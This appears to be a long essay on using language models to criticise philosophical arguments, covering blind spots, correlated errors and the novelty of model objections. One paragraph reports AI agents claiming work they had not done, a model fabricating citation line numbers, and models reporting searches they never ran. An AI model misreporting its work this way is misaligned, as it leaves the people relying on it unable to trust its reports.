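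Models can also copy human mistakes in judging other people's reasoning. Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet problems that call for Bayes' rule, then asked them to assess a person who had reasoned in the same way. Like people in earlier research, the models condemned others for judgments they had made themselves, and did so more strongly than people do. A critic with this bias would object to a sound inference, and a human judge who shares it might uphold the objection.

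A model trained only on nineteenth-century physics would probably have accepted the arguments for the ether, because nearly everything it had learned from would have treated the ether as real. It could have pointed out a gap in a physicist's derivation, but it would have had little basis for questioning the assumption that light needs a medium. Today's models are similarly limited when a philosopher's argument rests on something that most of the literature takes for granted.

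Many human authors also use a model before they ask for criticism. If a philosopher has taken the main argument from a conversation with Claude, asking Claude for objections is closer to self-critique than to independent criticism, even if the philosopher wrote every sentence.

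## How shared blind spots limit the value of repeated criticism

Running a language model critic a second time may catch a flaw that the first run missed by chance, because the model's output varies, but it won't catch a flaw that the model misses every time. Separating chance misses from permanent ones makes it possible to calculate how much repetition is worth.

Suppose that a share *b* of flawed arguments have only flaws that the critic never finds. The critic catches each of the other flawed arguments with probability *d* in each round, and sound arguments always survive. A flawed argument then survives *n* rounds with probability b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ, and the likelihood ratio of surviving them all is:

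likelihood ratio = 1 / [b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ]

With more rounds, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/b, which it can never exceed. The table uses b = 0.25, d = 0.6 and a reader who starts at 30% confidence. For comparison, it also shows the results of treating every round as an independent test.

| Rounds survived | Likelihood ratio | Confidence | Ratio if rounds were independent | Confidence if rounds were independent |
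|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.54 | 3.3 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.59 | 6.0 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.62 | 20 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.63 | 395 | 0.99 |

One round rejects 45% of flawed arguments (0.75 × 0.6), so surviving it has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. A reader who treats the rounds as independent would compound that ratio to about 20 after five rounds. But the rounds aren't independent, because each one removes only flawed arguments that the critic can fault. After five rounds, 97% of the remaining flawed arguments are in the critic's blind spot, so surviving a sixth adds almost no evidence.

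As with the credulous judge, false alarms don't change these ratios if bad objections eliminate sound and flawed arguments equally often.

The assumption that a critic never finds the flaws in its blind spot is an idealisation, since it might occasionally find even a very hard one. If it had a 2% chance per round of catching such a flaw, five rounds would give a ratio of 4.3 instead of 3.9. Repeated criticism could therefore pass the ceiling of 4, but reaching a ratio of 30 would take about a hundred rounds.

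The value of *b* depends on the author as well as the critic, and is probably largest when they are the same model.

### Adding a second critic

Suppose a second critic also has a blind spot that covers 25% of flawed arguments. If the two blind spots are independent, only 6.25% of flawed arguments escape both critics however often they look, and the most that surviving criticism can multiply the odds that an argument is sound rises from 4 to 16. A reader who started out 30% confident in the argument could then reach 87%, compared with 63% for one critic. If the blind spots overlap so much that 20% of flawed arguments escape both, the maximum is only 5 and the reader can reach 68%.

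The overlap therefore matters more than the number of critics. An intermediate case is a correlation of 0.25 between the critics' blind spots, the same as the correlation between models' mistakes on false statements in Gorbett and colleagues' study. About 11% of flawed arguments would then escape both critics, and the ceiling would be about 9.

### Why separate critics miss the same flaws

Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make safety-critical software more reliable by having several teams each write their own version of a program. In this method, called *N-version programming*, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail once in a thousand runs will fail together only once in a million.

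Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that having separate teams write software is not enough to make their programs fail independently. Their argument also applies to critics.

1. For each flaw, let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen critic misses it.
2. If an author chooses two critics independently, the probability that both miss that flaw is θ².
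3. Averaged over all flaws, the probability that both miss is the mean of θ².
4. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. So:

P(both miss) = (mean miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across flaws

The first term is what independence would predict. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find. A flaw that one critic misses is more likely to be hard to find, so the next critic is more likely to miss it too. This happens even if the critics have never communicated and share no training.

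In a small example from Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), *Modelling software design diversity*, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often, because nearly all the failures occur on a few hard inputs.

The blind-spot formula is a special case of the same result, with two runs of one critic in place of two critics. The miss rate is 1 for a quarter of flawed arguments and 0.4 for the rest, so its mean is 0.55 and its variance is 0.0675. The chance that both rounds miss the flaw is 0.55² + 0.0675, or 0.37, which gives the ratio of 2.7 in the table. In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews both missed 57.3% of the planted errors, slightly more than the 53% expected if the misses were independent.

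Critics can have a low average miss rate and still not be independent. Eckhardt and Lee, writing about software versions, warn against inferring independence from a low average failure rate, because the variance in that rate across inputs measures the departure from independence. In one of their examples, a system that would need five versions if failures were independent needs seventeen.

A majority vote can also miss a flaw more often than a single critic would. Suppose 60% of critics miss a flaw. A majority of three critics will miss it 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel will almost always miss it. If one good objection is enough to reject the argument, three critics will let the flaw through only 22% of the time. An author who consults several models should therefore have a judge assess each objection on its merits instead of counting how many models objected.

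#### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million further tests and compared their answers with those of a program they had already checked extensively.

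Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the shortcut fails in borderline cases. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for either mistake. The shared faults they had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain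 them.

A critic of an argument might share similar mistakes with its author. People and models can separately reach a principle that holds in every familiar case but fails in others, or a list of options that omits one, and think it is right. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing removes mistakes peculiar to one programmer more easily than common misconceptions. If so, common misconceptions will make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes as testing continues.

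Their result comes from 27 versions of one small program, and they say it does not show that N-version programming fails. Littlewood and colleagues point out that majority votes among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some of these trios did worse than some single versions. The improvement was smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently.

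In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and found the same pattern. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three.

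In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, and voting among five achieved 44%. The share fell below 30% when the same model had written all the programs.

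### Critics that use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same pool, so that what is hard for one team is on average equally hard for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams must use different methods. Each method then has its own miss rate for each flaw, and the formula becomes:

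P(both miss) = (mean miss rate of A) × (mean miss rate of B) + covariance of the two miss rates

The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for one method to find tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case two critics do better together than two independent critics would.

Suppose half of flawed arguments have a gap in their logic and half have a false premise. Critics using method A write out every inference, and miss 10% of the gaps and 70% of the false premises. Critics using method B look for evidence against each premise, and miss 70% of the gaps and 10% of the false premises. Either kind of critic misses 40% of flaws overall, so two critics would both miss 16% if their errors were independent. Two critics using method A both miss 25%, because both are poor at spotting false premises. If one critic uses each method, both miss only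 7%. The likelihood ratio of surviving both critics is about 14 when they use different methods and 4 when they use the same one.

A different method can also be too weak to be worth using. If method B missed 90% of the gaps and 60% of the false premises, A and B together would miss 25.5% of flaws, slightly more than two critics using A. Authors rarely know these rates for their critics. Similarly, Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real software project. They still expect combining different methods to work better than repeating one, as long as the methods are about equally good.

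For arguments, this is a reason to vary the task as well as the model. An author could ask one critic to reconstruct the argument step by step, another to search for cases where a premise fails, and a third to look for published evidence against it. Asking three models for "the strongest objection" is more likely to produce three attacks on the same weak point. Different tasks won't help with a false premise that every model accepts, because a critic searching for counterexamples may dismiss a valid one.

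### Revising until the argument passes

The calculations so far assume that the argument stays the same. If an author revises after each objection and stops at the first report with no objections, nearly every argument will eventually pass, whether or not the final version is sound. The likelihood ratio of passing is then close to 1, so the pass by itself is almost no evidence that the argument is sound.

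This depends on the author revising until the argument passes. DeepSeek's system stopped revising a proof after 16 rounds even if the proof had not passed, so passing could distinguish good proofs from bad ones.

The revisions may still be evidence. Suppose, as before, that 300 of 1,000 arguments are sound, 525 have a flaw that the critic catches 60% of the time, and 175 have a flaw that it never catches. Suppose also that the author repairs every flaw the critic catches without introducing new ones.

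| Rounds of criticism and repair | Sound | Flaw the critic can find | Flaw the critic never finds | Ceiling on the ratio for surviving further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 525 | 175 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 615 | 210 | 175 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 741 | 84 | 175 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 791 | 34 | 175 | 1.2 |

Over three rounds, repairs raise the share of arguments that are sound from 30% to 79%. If the author had only reworded each flawed passage until the critic stopped noticing the flaw, all 1,000 arguments would eventually pass, but only 300 would be sound. If half the repairs worked and the other half hid the flaw, about 56% would end up sound. A reader can't tell which of these happened without comparing the drafts.

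The last column shows that, even when every repair works, the share of flawed arguments in the critic's blind spot rises from a quarter at the start to 84% after three rounds. Further criticism by the same critic is then nearly worthless, so an author who has revised heavily with one critic should use another for the final test.

Popov and Littlewood (2004) found a related effect in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. When engineers debug two programs with the same tests, both programs improve, but on average their remaining failures become more alike than if each had its own tests. Popov and Littlewood also consider *back-to-back testing*, in which engineers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate only when the answers differ. In the worst case, the programs always give the same wrong answer when both fail. Testing then corrects only the failures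 that the programs don't share, so each program improves but the pair is no more reliable than before. An author who asks two chatbots about an argument and reconsiders only the points on which they disagree runs the same risk.

Because fixing software can introduce a new fault, Littlewood and colleagues recommend the conservative course of treating a repaired program as new and counting only the tests it has passed since the last fix. For an argument, the same rule excludes every round of criticism before the final revision. An author who always stops at the first report that finds no problems will have only one clean round to count, and will have got it by choosing when to stop. It is better to settle the final text first, decide how many fresh rounds it will face, and report the result even if the text fails.

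The same review explains why later repairs usually achieve less. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later fixes remove rarer ones. In a study of large IBM systems, a third of the faults found were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Late objections to an argument may likewise concern small problems, but a flaw can be hard to notice and still fatal. A false premise undermines an argument even if nobody notices it, whereas a software fault does little harm if it is rarely triggered.

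### Whether varied evidence always counts for more

According to what philosophers of science call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. This implies that passing two different critics is better evidence for an argument than passing the same critic twice. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found exceptions to the thesis in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*.

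They consider sources that may be unreliable, such as instruments or witnesses. A reliable witness always tells the truth, while an unreliable one says "yes" with probability *a*, whatever the facts. The listener gives each witness a probability *r* of being reliable. The question is whether two "yes" answers about the same fact are better evidence when they come from one witness or from two.

In one of their examples, *a* and *r* are both 0.2 and the hypothesis starts at 50%. The fact in question has a 90% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Two "yes" answers from one witness raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80%, but one "yes" from each of two witnesses raises it only to 77%.

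Two "yes" answers from one witness can be better evidence than one "yes" from each of two witnesses, because repetition is also evidence about the witness. A witness who answers at random has only a 4% chance of saying "yes" twice, so two "yes" answers raise the probability that the witness is reliable from 20% to 76%. If two witnesses each say "yes" once, the probability that each one is reliable rises only to 46%. Bovens and Hartmann prove that one witness is better whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 1/2, which requires witnesses who are probably unreliable and who seldom say "yes" at random.

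If "yes" means that an argument passes, the critic in the example is either competent or gives random verdicts that are rarely passes. Two passes therefore suggest that it is competent. But the assumption of randomness is wrong for an author worried about blind spots, because a critic with a blind spot passes the same flawed argument on every run.

Claveau (2013) made this objection in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* and proposed modeling unreliable sources as systematically biased. A biased witness who says "yes" once will say "yes" again, so the second answer adds nothing. With the numbers from the example, the probability of the hypothesis is 65% after either one or two answers from the same witness, but two independent witnesses still raise it to 77%. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier prove that two fully independent biased sources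 always provide more support than one biased source consulted twice.

Claveau and Grenier also found new exceptions to the thesis. In some, checking two different consequences of a hypothesis supports it less than checking one consequence twice. Others arise when sources are partly independent, as two language models are. In Claveau's earlier work, exceptions occurred only if sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, but Claveau and Grenier found some even when sources were probably reliable. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

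Some of these exceptions shouldn't matter to someone testing an argument. When Claveau and Grenier compare fully shared checks with fully separate ones, their formulas give no exceptions if a true hypothesis guarantees that all its consequences hold. Checks on an argument can meet this condition. An argument without serious flaws has no serious gap in its logic and no badly mistaken premise, so checking for both problems is better than checking for one of them twice. The exceptions arise only when the checks look for weaker signs of quality that a good argument might lack, such as agreement with most experts' intuitions.

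Real critics make errors that are neither entirely random nor entirely fixed. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) models such sources as either reliable but subject to random error, or biased but not on every occasion. A language model can also miss one flaw by chance and another nearly every time. Running it again can help catch the flaws it missed by chance, but only a different critic or method is likely to help catch the others.

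### When nobody knows the size of the blind spot

Nobody knows *b* for philosophical arguments, so the ceiling of 4 used above is only an illustration. Readers can still use the formula to work out what they must assume about the blind spot to justify a given level of confidence. The table keeps the 60% chance per round of detecting other flaws and the starting confidence of 30%.

| Share of flawed arguments in the blind spot | Highest possible ratio | Confidence after one round | Confidence after five rounds | Highest possible confidence |
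|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Across the whole range, confidence lies between 34% and 50% after one round of criticism, and between 36% and 88% after five. Relying on more rounds therefore makes an author's conclusion depend more on a number that nobody has measured.

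A reader who is unsure about *b* should average its possible values and calculate the ceiling from that average. If *b* is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, a flawed argument has on average a 25% chance of being in the blind spot, so the ceiling is 4. Averaging the two corresponding ceilings, 20 and 2.2, would give about 11, which is too high. Larger values of *b* matter more because they account for most of the flawed arguments that survive. Even a 10% chance that the critic can't detect any serious flaw in arguments of a certain kind limits the ratio to 10, however well the critic might perform otherwise.

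Experiments with planted flaws could narrow the range. Until then, readers can work out what they would have to assume to become more confident in an argument. Going from 30% to 90% confidence requires a likelihood ratio of 21. Anyone who does so because the argument has survived one critic many times is therefore assuming that fewer than one in 21 flawed arguments fall in that critic's blind spot.

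## Whether models raise objections that are not in the literature

Philosophers who have worked on a topic for years have usually read the published objections and answered them or changed their arguments to avoid them. They therefore learn little from a critic that only repeats those objections.

Suppose published objections identify the flaw in 70% of beginners' flawed arguments on some topic. A critic catches 80% of those arguments but only 10% of the rest, and a perfect judge rejects every mistaken objection, so sound arguments always survive. The critic then catches 59% of beginners' flawed arguments, and survival raises confidence that an argument is sound from 30% to 51%. If a specialist has already removed every flaw that the literature describes, the same critic catches only 10% of the specialist's flawed arguments, and survival raises confidence from 30% to only 32%.

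An old objection is as useful as a new one if the author has never seen it, and few authors know the literature of every neighbouring field. New objections matter most when the author already knows the old ones, or when everyone who has written on the topic shares the same mistaken assumption.

### Restated, transferred and new objections

The long debate over the ontological argument for God's existence has examples of objections with different degrees of novelty.

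- A *restated objection* makes a published criticism of the same argument in other words. In the eleventh century, the monk Gaunilo objected that Anselm's version of the argument would also prove that a perfect island exists. A chatbot that replaces the island with a perfect pizza has restated Gaunilo's objection.
- A *transferred objection* applies a known criticism to an argument that nobody has used it against. Gaunilo used an argument's own reasoning to reach an unacceptable conclusion. In 2007, the philosopher Keith Frankish did something similar to the zombie argument. He imagined "anti-zombies", purely physical copies of us that are conscious. If they are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, the same style of reasoning leads to the conclusion that consciousness is physical.
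- A *new objection* identifies a problem that nobody has described before. Many textbooks credit Kant with the objection that existence is not a property that could be part of a thing's concept. But Pierre Gassendi had already told Descartes in 1641 that existence is not a perfection.

To check which kind an objection is, it helps to separate its target from what it says about the target. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation when comparing reviews of scientific papers. An earlier text that makes the same criticism of the same target proves that an objection is a restatement. To show that an objection is a transfer, someone has to find the same criticism of a different target, then search for earlier uses of it against this target and find none. A new objection has no earlier match, so the only evidence that it is new is a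 search that found neither a restatement nor a transfer.

A literature search can miss an earlier version of a model's objection. The earlier version may be in a footnote, a referee report or another language, or use terms that the searcher wouldn't think to look for. Suppose 80% of a model's objections have a precedent and a search finds 70% of those precedents. If a search for a given objection finds nothing, the chance that the objection is new rises from 20% to only about 45%.

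Asking the model for the source is even less reliable. A commenter on the Daily Nous post *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* asked Claude where a couplet from a famous epic poem came from. Claude named several wrong sources, and when the commenter supplied the right poem, it made up the line numbers. A model may also report a search it never ran. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 135 follow-ups to scientific papers, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. An author who relies on a model's literature search should therefore check the record of what the model looked up.

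Novelty also doesn't make an objection good, since any critic can raise new objections that are too weak to publish. The relevant evidence is how often models raise objections that are both new and correct.

### Flaws that experts had missed

The clearest cases come from cryptography and mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and two years of expert review had missed it. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

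The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is closer in form to a philosophical definition, because it was a general claim that counterexamples could refute. It held that any two corners of a polyhedron (a shape with flat faces, in any number of dimensions) are joined by a fairly short path along the edges, one whose length grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of faces. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization.

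A month earlier, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open mathematical problems (Weinberg 2026, *Those OpenAI Math Results*). The average result took about three hours of computing. Models can therefore do more than repeat what they have read, at least in mathematics.

In these fields, people can find out whether a model is right without relying on its judgment. The proof checker Lean accepted the Hirsch disproof. Cryptographers can check an attack by working through the mathematics and trying it on small keys. Such checks also let a system search through thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail. Philosophical critics can generate as many ideas but have no similar way to discard the bad ones.

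With a checker, it also matters less whether people can follow the reasoning. Weinberg quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the OpenAI results "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", but thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from them. A badly written proof can still be correct, but an objection in ethics has to persuade a judge who understands it, so a good objection that nobody can follow will fail along with the bad ones.

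Lean could check only part of a philosophical objection. For example, it could check whether a formal definition of "game" excludes make-believe without rules, but not whether such make-believe is a game.

The mathematical results also include only successes. They show that models can find flaws that experts missed, but calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many flaws the models looked for and failed to find. An author who pastes an essay into a chatbot also uses far less computing than Anthropic used on HAWK.

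### Model and human reviews of the same papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues studied more ordinary criticism by having GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The models reviewed versions written before the journals' reviewers had commented, and each model could make up to five criticisms of a paper. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms by models and people.

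About 74% of the models' criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper as a human reviewer's criticism. No human reviewer of the paper had raised the other 26% (margin of error 16% to 35%). Scientists rated these criticisms nearly as highly as the ones that human reviewers had also made.

| Rating | Model criticisms that a human also made | Model criticisms that no human made |
|---|---|---|
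| Correct | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| Highly significant (of the correct ones) | 63.5% | 57.6% |
| Correct, highly significant and well supported | 54.8% | 48.1% |

About one model criticism in eight (26% × 48.1%) met all three standards and was missing from the human reviews. The models made about four criticisms per paper, so an author could expect roughly one such criticism from every two model reviews. These criticisms are a useful addition to the human reviews, but the models are far from finding most of what people miss.

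Even combined, the three models raised only 59% of the human reviewers' criticisms that met all three standards. A paper that survived all three models could still have faced several serious objections from its reviewers.

The models' criticisms were also much more alike than the human reviewers'. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, and found that 21% of the pairs made the same point when both reviewers were models and 3% when both were people. Two model reviews with about four criticisms each have about 18 possible pairs, so three or four would match. Two human reviews with about nine criticisms each have about 77 pairs, so two or three would match. The models therefore shared most of their criticisms, while the people shared about a quarter of theirs. The limit of five may have contributed by making each model choose the most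 obvious problems.

The points raised by a model and a person overlapped only slightly more than those raised by two people, and the difference was within the margin of error. Adding one model to a group of human critics therefore adds about as many different points as adding another person, but a second and third model add much less.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with weaker evidence about quality. AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones, then surveyed authors and reviewers. Among the reviewers and the senior committee members who oversaw them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and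 14.0% disagreed.

Authors were less impressed, with only 34.4% agreeing that the AI review raised important points that the human reviews omitted and 37.6% disagreeing. Among reviewers and committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Respondents also rated AI reviews as more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues. These results suggest that many of the extra points were correct but not decisive, although the survey was voluntary and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

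Both studies count a criticism as new if none of the paper's two or three reviewers made it. Such a criticism may still be standard in the field, and the reviewers may have thought of it and left it out. The share of model criticisms that are new to the literature must therefore be lower than 26%, perhaps much lower.

The results may not carry over to philosophy either. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, one model read the code submitted with a chemistry paper, noticed that nothing protected a calculation from a certain kind of input, and ran the code to show that it crashed. Human reviewers often don't have time to inspect code, so a model can find new problems just by reading it. Philosophy papers rarely have parts that reviewers neglect, so a critic usually has to find something new in passages that other readers have already studied.

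### How often models make the same argument

Models seem to converge on open questions too. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by people and by five models on 195 questions from the *New York Times* series "Room for Debate", such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. They counted an essay's main argument as unique if no other essay on that question from the same group, human or model, made substantially the same argument. 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

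On cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Another wrote that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred and not just a neurosis. Only one model made that argument, and only after the researchers asked for varied answers.

The contrast probably exaggerates how different people and models are. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors tend to invite people who disagree. The researchers also reduced each model's answers to a single representative argument per question, which could leave out unusual arguments the model produced occasionally.

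The models' arguments varied more when the researchers told each model to write several essays that differed as much as possible. Between 45% and 82% of a model's main arguments were then unique, depending on the model. Each model still produced only 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models covered 74%, including nearly all of the arguments that several people had made but only 68% of those that a single person had made. Someone looking for unusual objections would therefore do better to ask several models for varied lists, though the lists will probably miss some objections that only one person would think of.

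About 40% to 52% of the varied arguments, depending on the model, had no counterpart in the human essays. One was that Americans are careful about hygiene in private but dangerously careless in public. But there were only about five human essays per question, so the lack of a counterpart is weak evidence that an argument is new and no evidence that it is good.

When essays shared a main argument, 41% of the supporting points in human essays were unique, compared with 9.1% in the models' essays. The models' points were also more often general and hedged, while people used concrete points specific to the topic. This matters for criticism because a general objection, such as that an argument ignores cultural differences, applies to so many arguments that a specialist has probably heard it. An objection to a particular inference is more likely to be new.

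Training may reinforce models' tendency to repeat common arguments. Evaluators designed to predict human preferences rated common arguments higher than rare ones, and a developer could use such ratings as rewards.

### What philosophers say about models' originality

Early reports from philosophers were unfavourable. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers at 14 American universities, some of whom tried GPT-4 during the interview. None thought that models could reliably help with serious critical thinking. They called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly", and one complained that they reinforced the status quo instead of offering substantive challenges. Several had found it easy to talk a model into contradicting itself. The interviews record how the models of 2024 seemed to philosophers, most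 of whom had less experience with them than philosophers have today.

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 philosophy scholars and students in China from 2023 to 2025. Each year, the participants wrote questions they thought would best distinguish people from models. A current model and a group of 11 philosophers with doctorates answered the questions, and the participants rated the answers out of five without knowing their source.

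| Year | Model | Average score, model | Average score, philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025, the model scored higher than the philosophers on all six criteria. Its lead was smallest for originality, with an average of 3.8 to their 3.6. Yet in the interviews, participants consistently denied that models were original. One compared a model's attempts at synthesis to "splicing" concepts that don't belong together. Another said that real depth comes from questioning what seems self-evident, and that a model always works within the framework it receives.

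In a later version of the study, published in 2026, the researchers call this mismatch "a failure of expectation calibration." They suggest that using AI made the philosophers think harder about which parts of philosophy are distinctively human, such as lived experience and the willingness to question one's own concepts. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, considers the less flattering possibility that the philosophers were moving the goalposts, and suspects that both explanations are partly right.

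Readers can also mistake an unfamiliar idea for an original one. Some participants were undergraduates, who would have had trouble recognising an idea borrowed from a specialist journal, and a model is trained on far more of those journals than anyone in the study had read. The interviews may be biased the other way, since participants knew they were talking about AI and some had opposed its use in philosophy from the start. Participants received 40 yuan a year, the price of a modest lunch, so the human answers may not have been the philosophers' best work.

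The ratings show that GPT-4.5 could sound as original as professional philosophers when answering questions. To find out whether its ideas were new, someone would have to trace them through the literature. Answering a question is also different from finding a new flaw in an argument that specialists have already examined.

### Whether it matters who raised an objection

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks that who wrote a text is evidence of whether it deserves attention. In the post that Daily Nous discusses, he grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But he says readers have limited time and can't fully assess work outside their field, so it helps to know that an expert thought the argument worth making. He calls this "evidence about evidence" and concludes that journals should reject papers written by AI, though he does not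 oppose every use of language models in philosophy.

His reasoning also applies to objections. If a specialist who seldom objects raises a problem, that alone is a reason to take the problem seriously. A chatbot asked for five objections will provide five, so its raising an objection is almost no evidence that the objection is good.

According to Leiter Reports (2026), defenders of AI in philosophy often ask whether anyone would care how researchers had found a cure for cancer, so long as it worked. Matthew Braham similarly suggested, in reply to Schwitzgebel, that a convincing answer to the problem of consciousness would be worth reading even if it came from an AI. These are good replies if readers can tell that the cure works or the answer is convincing. Clinical trials can show that a cure works, but philosophers would have to examine the answer themselves, and Schwitzgebel's point is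 that they can't examine everything.

Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a person wrote the paper. This works for published papers, but an objection from a chatbot usually hasn't been reviewed, so the author whose argument it criticizes has to decide whether to spend an afternoon on it.

This decision is hardest when the objection is new. A judge can recognise a restated objection and look up the standard replies. A new one may be insightful or confused, and either kind can be hard to follow. A commenter writing as "Meme" described reading a hard passage by Claude with no confidence that it made sense. Before AI, "Meme" had assumed that a difficult text would reward the effort. A judge who gives up on difficult objections from models will dismiss some of the new ones, and the argument will survive because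 they were never properly assessed. Patrick Lin raised the related problem that people using AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

Who wrote an objection matters less once someone has examined it thoroughly, and a model's good record can also change what its authorship indicates. Scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. A scientist therefore has some reason to read a criticism from that model before knowing whether it is right. Philosophers would need similar results for philosophical objections before trusting models as much.

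### Searching for objections at scale

David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, agrees that models struggle to produce truly innovative insights and tend to dwell on minor technical points. In *AI for Philosophy* (Strohmaier 2026), he argues that they can still advance philosophy because they can search so widely. A question in metaphysics may depend on results in semantics, the theory of knowledge or physics, and few people know all these literatures. AI systems could find relevant claims in other debates, translate published theories into formal terms and use software to construct counterexamples. He thinks models have already shown enough inventiveness for this work in mathematics, though that inventiveness is modest.

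Strohmaier mostly expects transferred objections, in the terms used above. Models may have their greatest advantage with these, because transferring an objection depends more on knowing two literatures than on having a new idea. For example, an economist's objection to a theory of rational choice could defeat a philosopher's argument in ethics that relies on the same theory, and it would be new to the philosopher even if every economist knew it.

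Eric Steinhart's comment on Schwitzgebel's argument fits this expectation. Before the Hirsch disproof, he wrote that AI systems weren't yet generating many deep new insights, but were good at combining old ideas or working through many small steps to improve old results. He was already impressed by systems in which one model generates ideas and another verifies them. One such system had found a flaw in a hypothesis about a common statistical procedure.

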